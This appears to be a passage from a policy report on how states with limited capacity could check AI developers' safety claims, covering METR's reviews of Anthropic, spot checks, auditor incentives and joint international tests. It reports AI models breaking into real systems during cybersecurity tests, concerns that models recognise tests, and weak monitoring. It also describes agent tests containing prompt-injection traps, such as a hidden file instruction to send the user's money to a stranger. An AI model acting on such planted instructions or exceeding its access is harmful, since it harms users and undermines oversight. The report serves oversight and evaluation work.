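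Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, shows how much a developer's own report can contain. One section covers misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. It makes eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. It then lists limitations, such as the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes.

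The report also contains some embarrassing admissions that a company wanting only to look good would probably have left out. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the 186-page report, points to an eleven-month gap in the screening software for chemical and biological risks that the company hadn't noticed earlier. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists a case in which unrestricted agents worked unmonitored with access to sensitive resources.

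Most developers can still choose what to disclose. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but these frameworks describe how a company plans to manage risks. Only a few jurisdictions have started to make such practices a legal requirement.

An official without access to the model can check whether the figures in a report agree with each other, whether the developer tested the version in the application, and whether the tests resemble the product's local use. But they can't tell whether the developer ran a test five times and reported only the best result.

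Missing results are easier to spot than false ones. According to *The perilous state of frontier AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Stanford's 2026 AI Index found that frontier developers consistently report capability benchmarks but leave most safety benchmarks blank. A blank could mean that the developer never ran the test or disliked the score. A regulator could remove the ambiguity by requiring developers to fill in a standard form, either entering a result or declaring that they didn't run the test. Developers commit no offence by leaving blanks in a voluntary report, but they would by making a false declaration on the form.

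Vague claims are harder to check. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, wants outside investigators to publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can, so that other scientists can form their own view. A regulator assessing a loan assistant can avoid much of this problem by asking narrower questions, such as whether the assistant misstates the interest rate in fewer than 1% of a given set of 500 conversations, which is much easier to test than whether it is safe.

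An honest and precise report may still be based on tests of people unlike the regulator's own population. Kashyap writes that suppliers' documents usually reflect tests in Europe or the United States, and that results on English data are no evidence of how well a model processes Thai medical notes. Some evidence from India suggests that the difference can be large. Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe three academic audits of commercial face and speech services, all of which found much worse performance on Indian faces or voices than on Western benchmarks. The drop may not be the same size for today's chatbots, which use different technology. A regulator should still treat the lack of local-language results as a gap in the evidence, however good the English score is.

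### What did METR see that the public couldn't?

In its August report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "low". METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) came out on 20 October. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal version of the report, and they call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes after the company's comments.

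The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

The internal version included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one. From these, Jurkovic and colleagues concluded that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A regulator with only the public report might therefore have reached the same verdict but trusted the safeguards too much. That mistake could become serious with the next model, which may have capabilities the current one lacks. An approval that depends on a model's limited capabilities should lapse when the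 developer releases a more capable version.

METR found a similar difference when it looked at how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In public, the company said AI was making the work significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public wording agreed with the central estimate but left out how close that estimate was to two and how unsure the company was.

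In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. A regulator that had tied extra testing to that threshold would have needed the private figures to know whether to start.

METR can't always share what it learns. 春夏冬 (2026) reported in October, in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, that Anthropic had given six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk team and had no right to veto publication of their risk analysis. But when METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) in November, Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential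 information that could help other developers move faster. Readers got METR's main conclusions but had to trust its judgement on evidence that METR said often had several plausible interpretations.

Outside review can also improve the developer's own records. Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems. Only while assembling files for METR, an outside evaluator, did staff notice that the search had missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. The undercount was apparently an honest mistake, so a penalty for lying might not have prevented it.

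METR has caught errors of reasoning too. Reviewing Anthropic's February report, METR (2026) found that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". The survey was also weak evidence about risk because it had too few respondents and its questions were badly framed. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, partly because of its own evaluations and partly because nobody had publicly reported that the model was automating research in a key field. A report's conclusion can be correct even when its reasoning is weak, so a regulator needs other evidence to check it.

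Even METR has difficulty replacing a developer's evidence with outside tests. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't establish an upper limit on what the model could do. It wanted more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic. For Mythos 5.1, METR had ten business days of access and relied primarily on Anthropic's information and its own knowledge of earlier models.

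All of these reviews concern one developer, which agreed to them. A company that refuses outside review may have better or worse reports, and a regulator in Hanoi or Nairobi would struggle to find out which. The regulator could at least ask for the internal version of a report under a confidentiality agreement, since Jurkovic and colleagues learned much from that document alone.

### When can spot checks replace full testing?

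Spot checks can replace full testing when the developer makes precise claims, can't predict which ones officials will check, and would lose more than it gained from a false report. Officials must also be able to repair the harm if they miss something.

Checking a precise claim can take very little work. Suppose a developer reports that its model answers 95% of a bank of local-language questions safely, when the true figure is 90%. Officials rerun 200 randomly chosen questions and investigate further if they find 16 or more unsafe answers. They would catch this false report about 86% of the time and wrongly suspect a developer whose 95% figure was accurate about 4% of the time. At three minutes an answer, one person could mark the sample in ten hours.

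A poor result would justify an investigation rather than an immediate penalty. The developer may have used a different set-up or updated the model since its own test, and either could explain the difference without any dishonesty. Officials would need a record of the exact model version, the instructions given to the model and the scoring rules.

Whether the developer bothers to be honest depends on what happens when officials catch it. Let *p* be the chance that the authority detects a false report, *F* the penalty and *g* the developer's gain from misreporting. Honest reporting pays if:

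*p* × *F* > *g*

The figures in this example are invented. The authority checks 20% of reports and catches 80% of the false ones it checks, so *p* is 16%. By misreporting, the developer avoids spending $1 million to fix the model's faults in the local language. It also launches earlier, which is worth 5% of the profit it expects to make in the country.

A developer can always leave the market, so it won't pay a fine larger than the profit it would lose by leaving. That profit is roughly the largest fine the state can collect, even if the law allows a higher one.

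| Expected profit in the country | Gain from misreporting | Expected penalty with 20% of reports checked | Share of reports the state must check |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 million | $3 million | $6.4 million | More than 9% |
| $10 million | $1.5 million | $1.6 million | More than 19% |
| $5 million | $1.25 million | $0.8 million | More than 31% |
| $1 million | $1.05 million | $0.16 million | Even checking all of them isn't enough |

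If the regulator checks 20% of reports, honest reporting is more profitable than misreporting only when the country is worth more than about $9.1 million to the developer. The penalty for misreporting is proportional to the size of the market, but the gain is fixed, because the developer saves the same $1 million by not fixing the model however few customers will use it. A smaller state therefore has to check a larger share of reports, probably with fewer people.

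The real limit on the penalty could be higher or lower than in this example. A court can seize the property of a developer with offices in the country, and the developer might lose customers elsewhere if news of a false report spread. But officials may hesitate to expel a model that thousands of local firms already use, and the developer would know this.

Spot checks would help a regulator with a small budget cover more products. The office that could test ten models a year has about 176 person-weeks for testing. If it spent half of that time on five full tests, and each spot check took two person-weeks including paperwork, it could also check 44 reports. Officials could reserve the full tests for products that might cause irreversible harm, such as surgical robots, and use spot checks where harm can be repaired, as when a bank refunds a customer whom its assistant misled about an interest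 rate.

Random checks also do little to reveal problems that a developer never tested for. If the developer's report doesn't cover drug doses, officials who rerun its tests won't discover that the model gets doses wrong. Officials also need some test questions of their own that they keep secret from developers.

### What happened when Gujarat stopped plants choosing their auditors?

A state short of testers might instead require developers to hire outside auditors, as Kazakhstan already does for owners who want a place on its trusted lists. The auditor's income then depends on the company it is judging. The best evidence on the effects of this dependence comes from audits of factory pollution in India.

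Large polluting plants in the state of Gujarat had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report them to the regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They randomly assigned about half to a reformed system and left the others to choose and pay their own auditors.

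The reforms changed several things at once:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Technical staff made random return visits and repeated some of the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates (fine airborne particles), while the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Even if every reported violation was real, the auditors caught only about 12% of violators, a smaller share than the paper review caught in the earlier Bayes example. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit.

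Auditors in the reformed system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard. The plants they audited also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the other plants. The experiment can't show exactly how much each reform contributed, because the researchers introduced most of them together.

The suspicious readings just below the limit suggest that AI regulators could, with little effort, check whether developers' scores cluster just above a pass mark. If the pass mark for safe answers is 90% and most applicants report 91%, officials should ask for the underlying answers. Such a cluster wouldn't prove cheating, since some developers may stop improving a model once it passes, but officials could use it to decide where to do spot checks.

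The payment reform should also transfer fairly well. Kazakhstan could choose the auditor itself, collect the audit fee from each owner and pay the auditor from a common fund. Vietnam could do the same for its outside certificates. Auditors would then have much less reason to please the applicant, although they could still hope for other work from the same company.

The auditor should also send its findings directly to the authority. According to Galdon Clavell and Magaard, Eticas's reports on the child-welfare model and on a Latin American job-matching system were never published. If the applicant controls the only copy, it can withhold a bad result and hire another auditor.

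Other parts of the Gujarat system would be harder to reproduce. Two engineers can measure the same chimney with the same equipment and expect similar readings, whereas an AI score depends on the questions, the instructions and the person marking the answers. The state could use the repeat tests to check an AI auditor's accuracy only if it had first fixed the method. Random assignment also requires a reasonable number of auditors, and if a state has only two qualified firms, both may already work for the applicant.

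A Gujarati factory also can't easily move away from its regulator, which could already punish serious polluters. Truthful audits were useful because officials could act on them. A foreign AI developer can leave more easily, so an honest audit may just lead it to withdraw its application. That would still protect local users from a bad product, but it wouldn't necessarily make the product safer.

### What can banks and hospitals test themselves?

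Deployers have customers, records and staff who speak the local language, all of which a foreign developer may lack. They also have licences and property in the country, so the state can punish them more easily.

In 2024 the Monetary Authority of Singapore, which licenses the country's banks, reviewed how selected banks managed AI and then published good practices for the whole industry. Kashyap explains that under these practices a bank should know what its AI systems do, test them before and after launch, ask suppliers to report changes to their models, and keep records that inspectors can examine.

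The good practices are guidance, so the authority can't fine a bank just for departing from them. But it can compare the bank's conduct with them during inspections and scrutinize careless banks more closely. Inspectors who already visit banks to review their lending can ask for the AI test records on the same visit, so the authority doesn't need a separate approval office to find out whether anyone has checked a system.

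To test a foreign loan assistant, a bank could collect several hundred real customer questions, remove the names and ask its loan officers to mark the assistant's answers. It could compare error rates across languages and customer groups, then repeat the test whenever the supplier changed the model. These tests wouldn't reveal a hidden ability to help hackers, so they can't replace specialist testing of frontier models.

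Kashyap also recommends a contract that gives the deployer advance notice of updates, a deadline for incident reports, help with inspections and the right to suspend use. The supplier should explain what the model is for, where it fails and which tests support those claims. If the supplier refuses, Kashyap suggests that the deployer test more, limit its uses of the model or decline to rely on it. A small bank may have little power to negotiate such terms alone, but a regulator could require them of every bank, so a supplier that rejected them would have to refuse the whole industry.

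Penalties look much more workable for deployers. If a bank saves $200,000 by skipping its tests, and the regulator has the same 16% chance of catching it, a fine above $1.25 million is enough to make testing worthwhile. Many banks could pay that, and few would give up their licence to avoid it.

Deployers have a conflict of interest too. A bank that has promised its board an AI assistant by June has a reason to test it with easy questions, much as Gujarat's auditors had a reason to report low readings. Inspectors could rerun a sample of each bank's tests, or have banks test each other's assistants. Banks that use the same model could share the cost of a common set of questions while keeping their customers' data separate.

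Some middle-income states can build on existing guidance, such as the Indonesian banking regulator's guidance on AI governance. Kashyap argues that neither Indonesia nor Malaysia needs to wait for an AI law before testing begins. Testing may be harder for hospitals, especially small ones with no data staff, and health ministries may not have inspectors who know what a good test record looks like. A ministry could start by having one large teaching hospital test a product for the others, then ask each of them to check it on a smaller sample of its own patients.

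This approach is weakest where the government itself is the deployer, as with most of the systems that need an outside certificate in Vietnam. An agency that uses software to stop benefits has no licence to lose, and any fine it pays only moves money from one part of the state to another. For these systems, someone outside the agency has to run the tests and be free to publish the results.

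## Can it rely on foreign evaluators or other states' approvals?

A state can rely on foreign evaluators for some of its testing, especially for dangers that don't depend on language or local practice, such as a model's ability to hack. But in December 2026 it would find few foreign approvals to rely on, and the governments with the best testers seldom share full reports. Someone would still have to test how the product behaves in the national language.

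### Four ways to borrow a test

A ministry can hire a foreign evaluator or join a test that several governments run together. It can also use another regulator's report as evidence for its own decision (reliance), or accept another state's certificate instead of doing its own check (recognition). These options give the ministry quite different information and power.

| Arrangement | What the importing state learns | What legal power it has |
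|---|---|---|
| Hiring a foreign evaluator | Answers to its own questions, and the raw results if the contract provides for them | Rights against the evaluator, but none against the developer |
| Joining a joint test | Test methods, and results for models the group chose | None over the developer, and often no right to rerun the test |
| Relying on a regulator's report | Whatever the other regulator and the developer agree to release | Full power to refuse the product or add conditions |
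| Recognising a certificate | Mainly that the product passed | Power to refuse only on the grounds its law or the agreement allows |

Hiring a foreign evaluator gives a state the most control over the test questions. Malaysia's health ministry could order 500 questions about drug doses in Malay and insist on seeing every answer. But the evaluator can't force a developer to grant access before release. If the developer refuses, the ministry must either have its own legal power to demand access or be willing to reject the application.

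Outside evaluators often get little time and limited access to models and information, according to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means. A ministry could be more precise by copying AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluators that Adan and colleagues use as a benchmark. It calls for evaluators to be able to make at least open-ended queries, to have enough computing power and time, and to be free to choose their methods and present their results.

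Reliance and recognition are easy to confuse. Suppose a foreign body has certified a surgical robot. If Vietnam relied on the body's report, its officials could still refuse the robot, for example because the tests left out a common operation. If Vietnam recognised the certificate, the robot would already meet the requirement. Vietnam has so far left recognition to later decisions.

### What could a regulator rely on in late 2026?

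The United States tests some frontier models before release. In May it announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and renegotiated ones with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). In a June executive order, it asked developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to their most capable models before wider release. Tom's Hardware reports that participation is voluntary, that a classified benchmark determines which models are covered, and that the order creates no licence. A model that completes this process therefore has no approval that another state could recognise.

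The state may not get a public report either. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House finalised its testing framework on 3 August but didn't disclose the document, the metrics or the starting date. The White House still hadn't released the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

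In *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, Londoño (2026) argues that outsiders can't judge whether the evaluators are competent or whether a company passed because of its political connections. Londoño accepts that details useful to attackers should stay secret, but sees no reason to hide the criteria or the definition of a covered model. The article's publisher, the Cato Institute, generally opposes regulation, but the objection is still a good one for a regulator in Hanoi, who would learn from a US clearance only that some officials had not objected, without knowing their grounds.

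The UK's AI Security Institute publishes more, including the hacking results for GPT-6.2 Astra, but its access to models depends partly on the US government. On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released two GPT-6 models. The White House had reportedly asked both companies not to share them with the UK institute until US authorities had tested them (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute*). The stated reason was to make sure US systems were secure first (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*, citing Reuters).

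The administration had reversed the request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report carried in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The interruption was short, but it affected a close ally with one of the world's best-funded institutes. A middle-income state probably can't expect better treatment, so its law shouldn't require approvals to wait for a British report.

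| Evidence | What outsiders can see | What a regulator could use it for |
|---|---|---|
| US tests before release | Very little | Almost nothing without a private briefing |
| UK institute's tests | Selected results | Judging hacking ability and other frontier risks |
| METR's reviews | Conclusions, sometimes with heavy redactions | Checking a developer's claims about catastrophic risk |
| Joint tests by several institutes | Detailed methods, and results for older or unnamed models | Designing its own tests |
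| China's filings | A list of accepted services | Confirming that a service has met China's requirements |

Even governments that want to cooperate have reasons to withhold information. A full report on biological risks, for example, could help someone make a weapon. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, proposes that the two institutes share some categories of information with their international partners, withhold others, and decide the rest case by case. Similarly, *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from the developers' group Frontier Model Forum, divides results into those for the public, those for trusted expert networks, and those that stay private.

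Kenya is the only middle-income state among the ten members of the main government network, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, written for the network, Canada's institute wants evaluators to publish enough for others to understand and trust their results. It makes an exception for material such as cyber test sets and working methods for defeating safeguards.

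A relying state could accept that exception if it received a confidential summary. The summary could leave out how to carry out the attack, but it would need to cover which version the evaluators tested, what access they had, how long they spent, what went wrong, and which risks they couldn't rule out.

### Joint tests are better for learning than for approval

The network has published three joint tests. In a pilot in November 2024, the US, UK and Singapore institutes tested Llama-3.1 405B on three benchmarks and found that it did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili. In February 2025, members tested the safeguards of Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B with more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) lists Malay, Swahili and Telugu among those languages. A separate part covered cybersecurity.

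The third test, in July 2025, covered AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on it. In the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, some tasks were openly criminal. Others were harmless but contained a trap, such as an instruction hidden in a file to send the user's money to a stranger. In another task, the agent had to post some tweets, one of which contained a password.

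Averaged across languages, the larger of the two models passed about 46% of the tasks and the smaller one about 23%. An agent could fail by doing harm, refusing a harmless task, or being unable to use its tools, so a failure doesn't necessarily mean that the agent did harm.

A regulator couldn't use these scores to approve anything. Seah and colleagues call the models only "Model A" and "Model B", so an official can't match either to an application. Each model attempted 156 tasks once in each language, so a score of 46% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points. The institutes say they were mainly studying how to test agents.

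The methods are more useful. Officials planning their own test could learn to translate a tool and its task together, because changing a name in only one of them can make the tool fail. They could also learn not to trust automated scoring, which usually disagreed with human reviewers most in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

Except in Mandarin Chinese, the automated scorers tended to be more lenient than people, which makes their errors worse for an approval authority. For example, they rated a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. One of the two scoring models officially supported only English, so a better choice of scorer might help, but the problem appears elsewhere too. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reviews work on Indian languages in which a model scoring individual answers reached an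 average agreement with people of 0.31, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was particularly low for Bengali and Odia.

Smaller joint tests may suit some states better. Singapore and Korea later ran one on data leaks, using 12 routine office tasks, and reported it in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026). Malaysia and Indonesia, whose national languages are closely related, could run a similar test without waiting for an invitation to the larger network.

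### Who controls a shared test?

A state can contribute a lot to a joint test and still be unable to repeat it. Adan and colleagues study this problem along four dimensions. The last column of the table applies them to Kenya's part in the 2025 test of agents.

| Dimension | Question | Kenya's position |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Who designs the test, and who controls the computing, data, money and model access? | Kenya wrote some tasks, while Singapore set the scoring and ran them |
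| Access | On what terms can evaluators use these resources, and for how long? | Access came through the exercise, with no published renewal terms |
| Adequacy | Is the test rigorous, and does it fit local conditions? | It included regional fraud tasks, but automated scoring was weak in Kiswahili |
| Independence | Can evaluators choose, publish, repeat and continue their work without someone else's consent? | Kenyan staff were credited as co-authors but had no documented right to rerun the test |

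They applied the same questions to twelve African projects from 2022 to 2025, chosen from more than 200 candidate sources. Three researchers coded each project separately and then resolved any disagreements. The projects fell into three groups.

| Group | Projects | Who had control |
|---|---|---|
| Extractive collaboration | The network's multilingual test, Kenya's part in the agent test, Georgia Tech's study of medical models, Barcelona's ultrasound study | Outsiders ran the tests and led all or most of the design |
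| Dependent innovation | Uhura, AfroBench, IrokoBench, Qhala's critique of a medical benchmark, a Rwandan-led review of AI in universities | Africans led the design but relied on outside resources or ran no models |
| Constrained independence | Sunbird, Lelapa's InkubaLM, SAfriSenti | Africans led the design and controlled at least some of the resources |

Only Sunbird and SAfriSenti reached a high level of independence. Projects that led their own design but depended on others for computing or model access reached "partial" independence at most.

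This result is less surprising than it looks, because the study counts the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence, an overlap Adan and colleagues acknowledge. They also code a foundation grant as under the evaluator's control but company credits as only partly so, because a company can withdraw credits midway through a project. That distinction is fair for a single project, but a regulator has to keep testing for years, and a foundation can decline to renew a grant.

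Most participants in the joint tests were rich, so the tests help show whether poverty alone explains why an institute did not run models. If it does, all the richer institutes should have run them. The table counts only the tests in which an institute has a recorded role.

| Institute | Ran models | Designed new parts | Led or co-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore and the United Kingdom (each) | All 3 tests | All 3 tests | All 3 tests |
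| Australia | Both tests | Both tests | Neither |
| United States and Japan (each) | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| France | 1 of 2 | Both tests | Neither |
| Korea | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | Neither |
| EU AI Office | 1 of 2 | Neither | Neither |
| Kenya | Neither | 1 of 2 | Neither |
| Canada | Neither | Neither | Neither |

In the multilingual test, Kenya's staff marked answers in Kiswahili and wrote the analysis for that language. In the agent test, they also built ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, along with the tools for them. Kenya had moved from marking answers to other people's questions to writing its own, but the published record contains no case of its institute running a model. Four institutes designed parts of the agent test without leading it, and Kenya's was the only one with no such case on record.

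Canada is a high-income country, but its record is similar. Its staff translated, marked and analysed Cantonese and Farsi, and they have no documented model runs either. National income therefore can't be the full explanation. Canada and Kenya may have agreed to specialise or may have had no choice, and it isn't clear from the documents which is true. The documents may also omit work that the smaller participants did.

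A model may change long after the joint test has ended, and a Kenyan regulator would then need to rerun the fraud tasks within weeks. It could use Moonshot, the testing platform that Singapore has released as open-source software, but it would still need computing power, an account with the model's developer and permission to reuse the other institutes' material.

Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the models, lead at least one part of the test, and be free to publish separately and keep using the tools. A small regulator should probably ask first for the right to keep and rerun the tests, which requires very little from the lead institute. Leading part of a test would give it more influence but could occupy most of its staff for months.

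### How medicines regulators use each other's work

Many medicines regulators also lack specialists, and the World Health Organization (WHO) encourages them to use other authorities' work. Under its 2021 guidance on good reliance practices, a regulator may give significant weight to someone else's assessment but remains responsible for its own decision. Recognition goes further, because the regulator accepts the other authority's decision.

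The WHO also runs a procedure for sharing its assessment and inspection reports on medicines with national regulators, in confidence and with the manufacturer's consent. The regulator checks that the product is the same one the WHO assessed and aims to decide within 90 days. Singapore's medicines authority has a similar fast route for drugs that at least two of its reference agencies have approved. Its target is 60 working days, compared with 270 for a full review.

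Those are targets, but there is some evidence of actual time savings. In East Africa, where national regulators assess some medicines jointly, registration times fell from about two years to roughly a year or less, according to accounts of the scheme's first years. That is a before-and-after comparison, and the regulators were making other reforms at the same time, so joint assessment may not account for the whole reduction.

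These schemes work because the relying regulator gets a detailed report on a product it can identify. Companies submit much of their evidence in a common format, and the regulator knows what the foreign authority checked. The regulator also needs at least a few people who can read the report critically and notice, for instance, that nobody tested whether the tablets last in a hot, humid warehouse.

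Even strong regulators limit what they recognise from each other. The European Union and the United States accept each other's inspections of medicine factories, but each still decides for itself whether to approve a drug. Mutual recognition also requires both sides to issue certificates, so a state with no working certifier could at most recognise foreign ones unilaterally.

Unilateral recognition is cheap, but if a state accepted certificates from ten countries, developers would have a reason to apply wherever the test was easiest, much as Gujarat's factories preferred lenient auditors. To limit this risk, the state could keep a short list of recognised bodies, spot-check the products they certify and remove any body whose certificates prove unreliable.

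Canada is developing a Trusted AI Certification and spending 50 million Canadian dollars to expand its institute, according to *Enhancing trust in artificial intelligence through increased transparency*, a page from its industry department, ISED. But until a certificate's tests are public, other states can't tell what they would be recognising.

### A model is not a pill

The comparison with medicines works best for a product whose software rarely changes, such as a surgical robot that its maker updates once a year, and is much weaker for a chatbot.

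| What reliance needs | Medicines | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The same product | A fixed formula, with rules for reporting changes | Hosted models can change without notice |
| Common standards | A shared file format and established trial methods | Early guidance on how to test |
| A decision to rely on | Approvals by many experienced regulators | Mostly voluntary tests that end without an approval |
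| A detailed report | Often public, or available in confidence | Depends on the developer and sometimes on its government |
| Similar use abroad | Mostly, with some differences in climate and disease | Often not, because languages, laws and products differ |

Officials can partly solve the problem of changing models. To check that an open-weight model is the same one covered by the foreign report, they can calculate a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the files, and compare it with the hash in the report. They can't see the files of a hosted model, so they need the developer to name the exact version, keep it available and declare any changes. The approval could lapse if the developer replaced that version without telling them.

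Common standards will take longer. The network completed its first best-practice guidance in 2026, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post by the UK's AISI. It covers how to choose benchmarks, make evaluations comparable, get a model's best performance and keep records. The guidance would help an official read a foreign report, but it doesn't set a pass mark. The network isn't trying to become an approval body. An earlier AISI post, *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, says the network has refocused on the science behind evaluation.

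A British test of a model's hacking ability also doesn't cover a Vietnamese bank's filter or the documents its assistant searches. AISI lists how to test whole systems among the questions members are still working on.

Even so, a foreign report can be valuable if the importing state tests what it leaves out. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 products submitted for approval are unsafe, 60 because of faults that appear in any language and 40 because of faults that appear only in the local one. A foreign test catches 80% of the products with general faults and none of those with local faults, and wrongly fails 10% of the safe products. A state that relied on this test alone would approve 52 unsafe products and 810 safe ones, so 6.0% of its approvals would be unsafe, compared with 10% if it approved every product.

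If the state added a local test that caught 80% of the local faults and wrongly failed 10% of the remaining safe products, it would approve 20 unsafe products and 729 safe ones. The unsafe share would fall to 2.7%, but the state would refuse another 81 safe products. A small office could afford this more easily than a full set of tests, since it could leave the biology laboratory and the simulated company network to someone else.

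It should choose the local tests carefully. France's institute, in advice that AISI summarises, recommends that evaluators with few resources first work out which results would change the decision. They can then start with light tests and go deeper only where those reveal a problem.

### Would a regional institute help?

Several neighbouring states could share the cost of one institute. In *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025), Segun, Adams and colleagues propose an African AI Safety Institute and tests in more than 25 African languages. They found that only 26.8% of the African states measured had done anything concrete about AI safety, accuracy or reliability.

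They also wrote that no African state had a dedicated AI safety institute, although Kenya was already taking part in the network's tests. Both may be true, because the tests include "government mandated offices" as well as institutes. Either way, the continent has very little standing capacity to share.

Neighbouring states that import the same models can save a lot of money by pooling their testing. If eight states shared the ten-model office described earlier, each would pay about $166,000 a year. A bloc could also threaten a larger penalty than one state could. In the earlier example, checking 20% of reports deterred false ones only if a developer expected more than about $9.1 million in profit from the country. Five markets that each offered $2 million in profit would together pass that threshold if all five agreed to exclude a developer that lied to any of them.

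Some shared resources already exist. Sharma and Munga (2026), in *South-South AI Collaboration*, note that South Africa's public supercomputing centre also serves researchers in neighbouring countries. In Latin America, more than thirty institutions contribute data to a regional language model, LatAm-GPT, and generally keep ownership of that data. A regional institute could collect test questions on similar terms, while each state keeps control of its own secret questions.

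But regional bodies can be slow. African Union states adopted a treaty for an African Medicines Agency in 2019, and it came into force in 2021, but the agency had no director-general until 2025. Sharma and Munga describe an Indian-backed network for teaching and medicine across Africa whose top-down structure, they argue, caused delays and unclear roles. AI testers would have less time to resolve such problems, because the models they planned to test might be obsolete by the time a regional testing office opened.

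A regional institute could also leave some of its own members in Kenya's position. If the host country ran every model and the other members only translated questions, they would still depend on the host's staff and priorities. Members could avoid this by giving each national regulator its own account on the testing platform and sending staff to the institute for a year or two at a time.

Shared testing seems more realistic if it starts with one language and one sector rather than a whole continent. Kenya and Tanzania could share a Kiswahili test for banking assistants, run it separately and compare the results. They would not need a treaty, and either could continue if the other dropped out.

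### Whose priorities come with the report?

The main political objection to reliance is that another state's tests reflect that state's concerns. For example, NIST (2026), the US standards agency, said that the American centre would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions. A government that recognised Chinese filings would partly be accepting Chinese judgements about what people are allowed to read.

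China also supports international bodies of its own. In *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the World Internet Conference, Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues (2025) call for a UN-centred system and mention China's proposal for a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Such a body might give poorer states more seats than the current network does. It wouldn't necessarily give them more say over the tests, because that would still depend on who wrote the questions and ran the models.

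Imported priorities can affect health as well as politics. Qhala, one of the twelve African projects, examined HealthBench, a medical benchmark from OpenAI. According to Adan and colleagues, the project's Kenyan researchers criticised the benchmark for neglecting tropical diseases and assuming Western clinical practice. A high score therefore might not be evidence that a model can help a nurse in western Kenya with a malaria case.

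This is a stronger argument against recognition than against reliance. A regulator that recognises a foreign certificate accepts the foreign list of risks along with the test, while one that relies on a foreign report can use the pages about cyberattacks, ignore those about political speech, and add its own questions about malaria.

A small office may drift from reliance into recognition. If it has two weeks and no test questions about malaria, its staff will probably approve whatever the foreign report supports. The WHO's formula, under which the national regulator remains responsible, doesn't prevent this by itself. A law could require officials to publish, for each approval, which risks they judged from a foreign assessment and which they tested at home. Doctors and journalists could then see which approvals involved no domestic testing.

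## How long would developers wait?

A developer would wait about three weeks for testing to start if the office had plenty of spare capacity, and five months or more if it had almost none. The wait depends on how often applications arrive, how long a test takes and how many teams do the testing. As the office gets busier, the wait rises slowly at first and then very steeply, so an office that copes well one year can be badly behind the next.

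### Three teams and a queue

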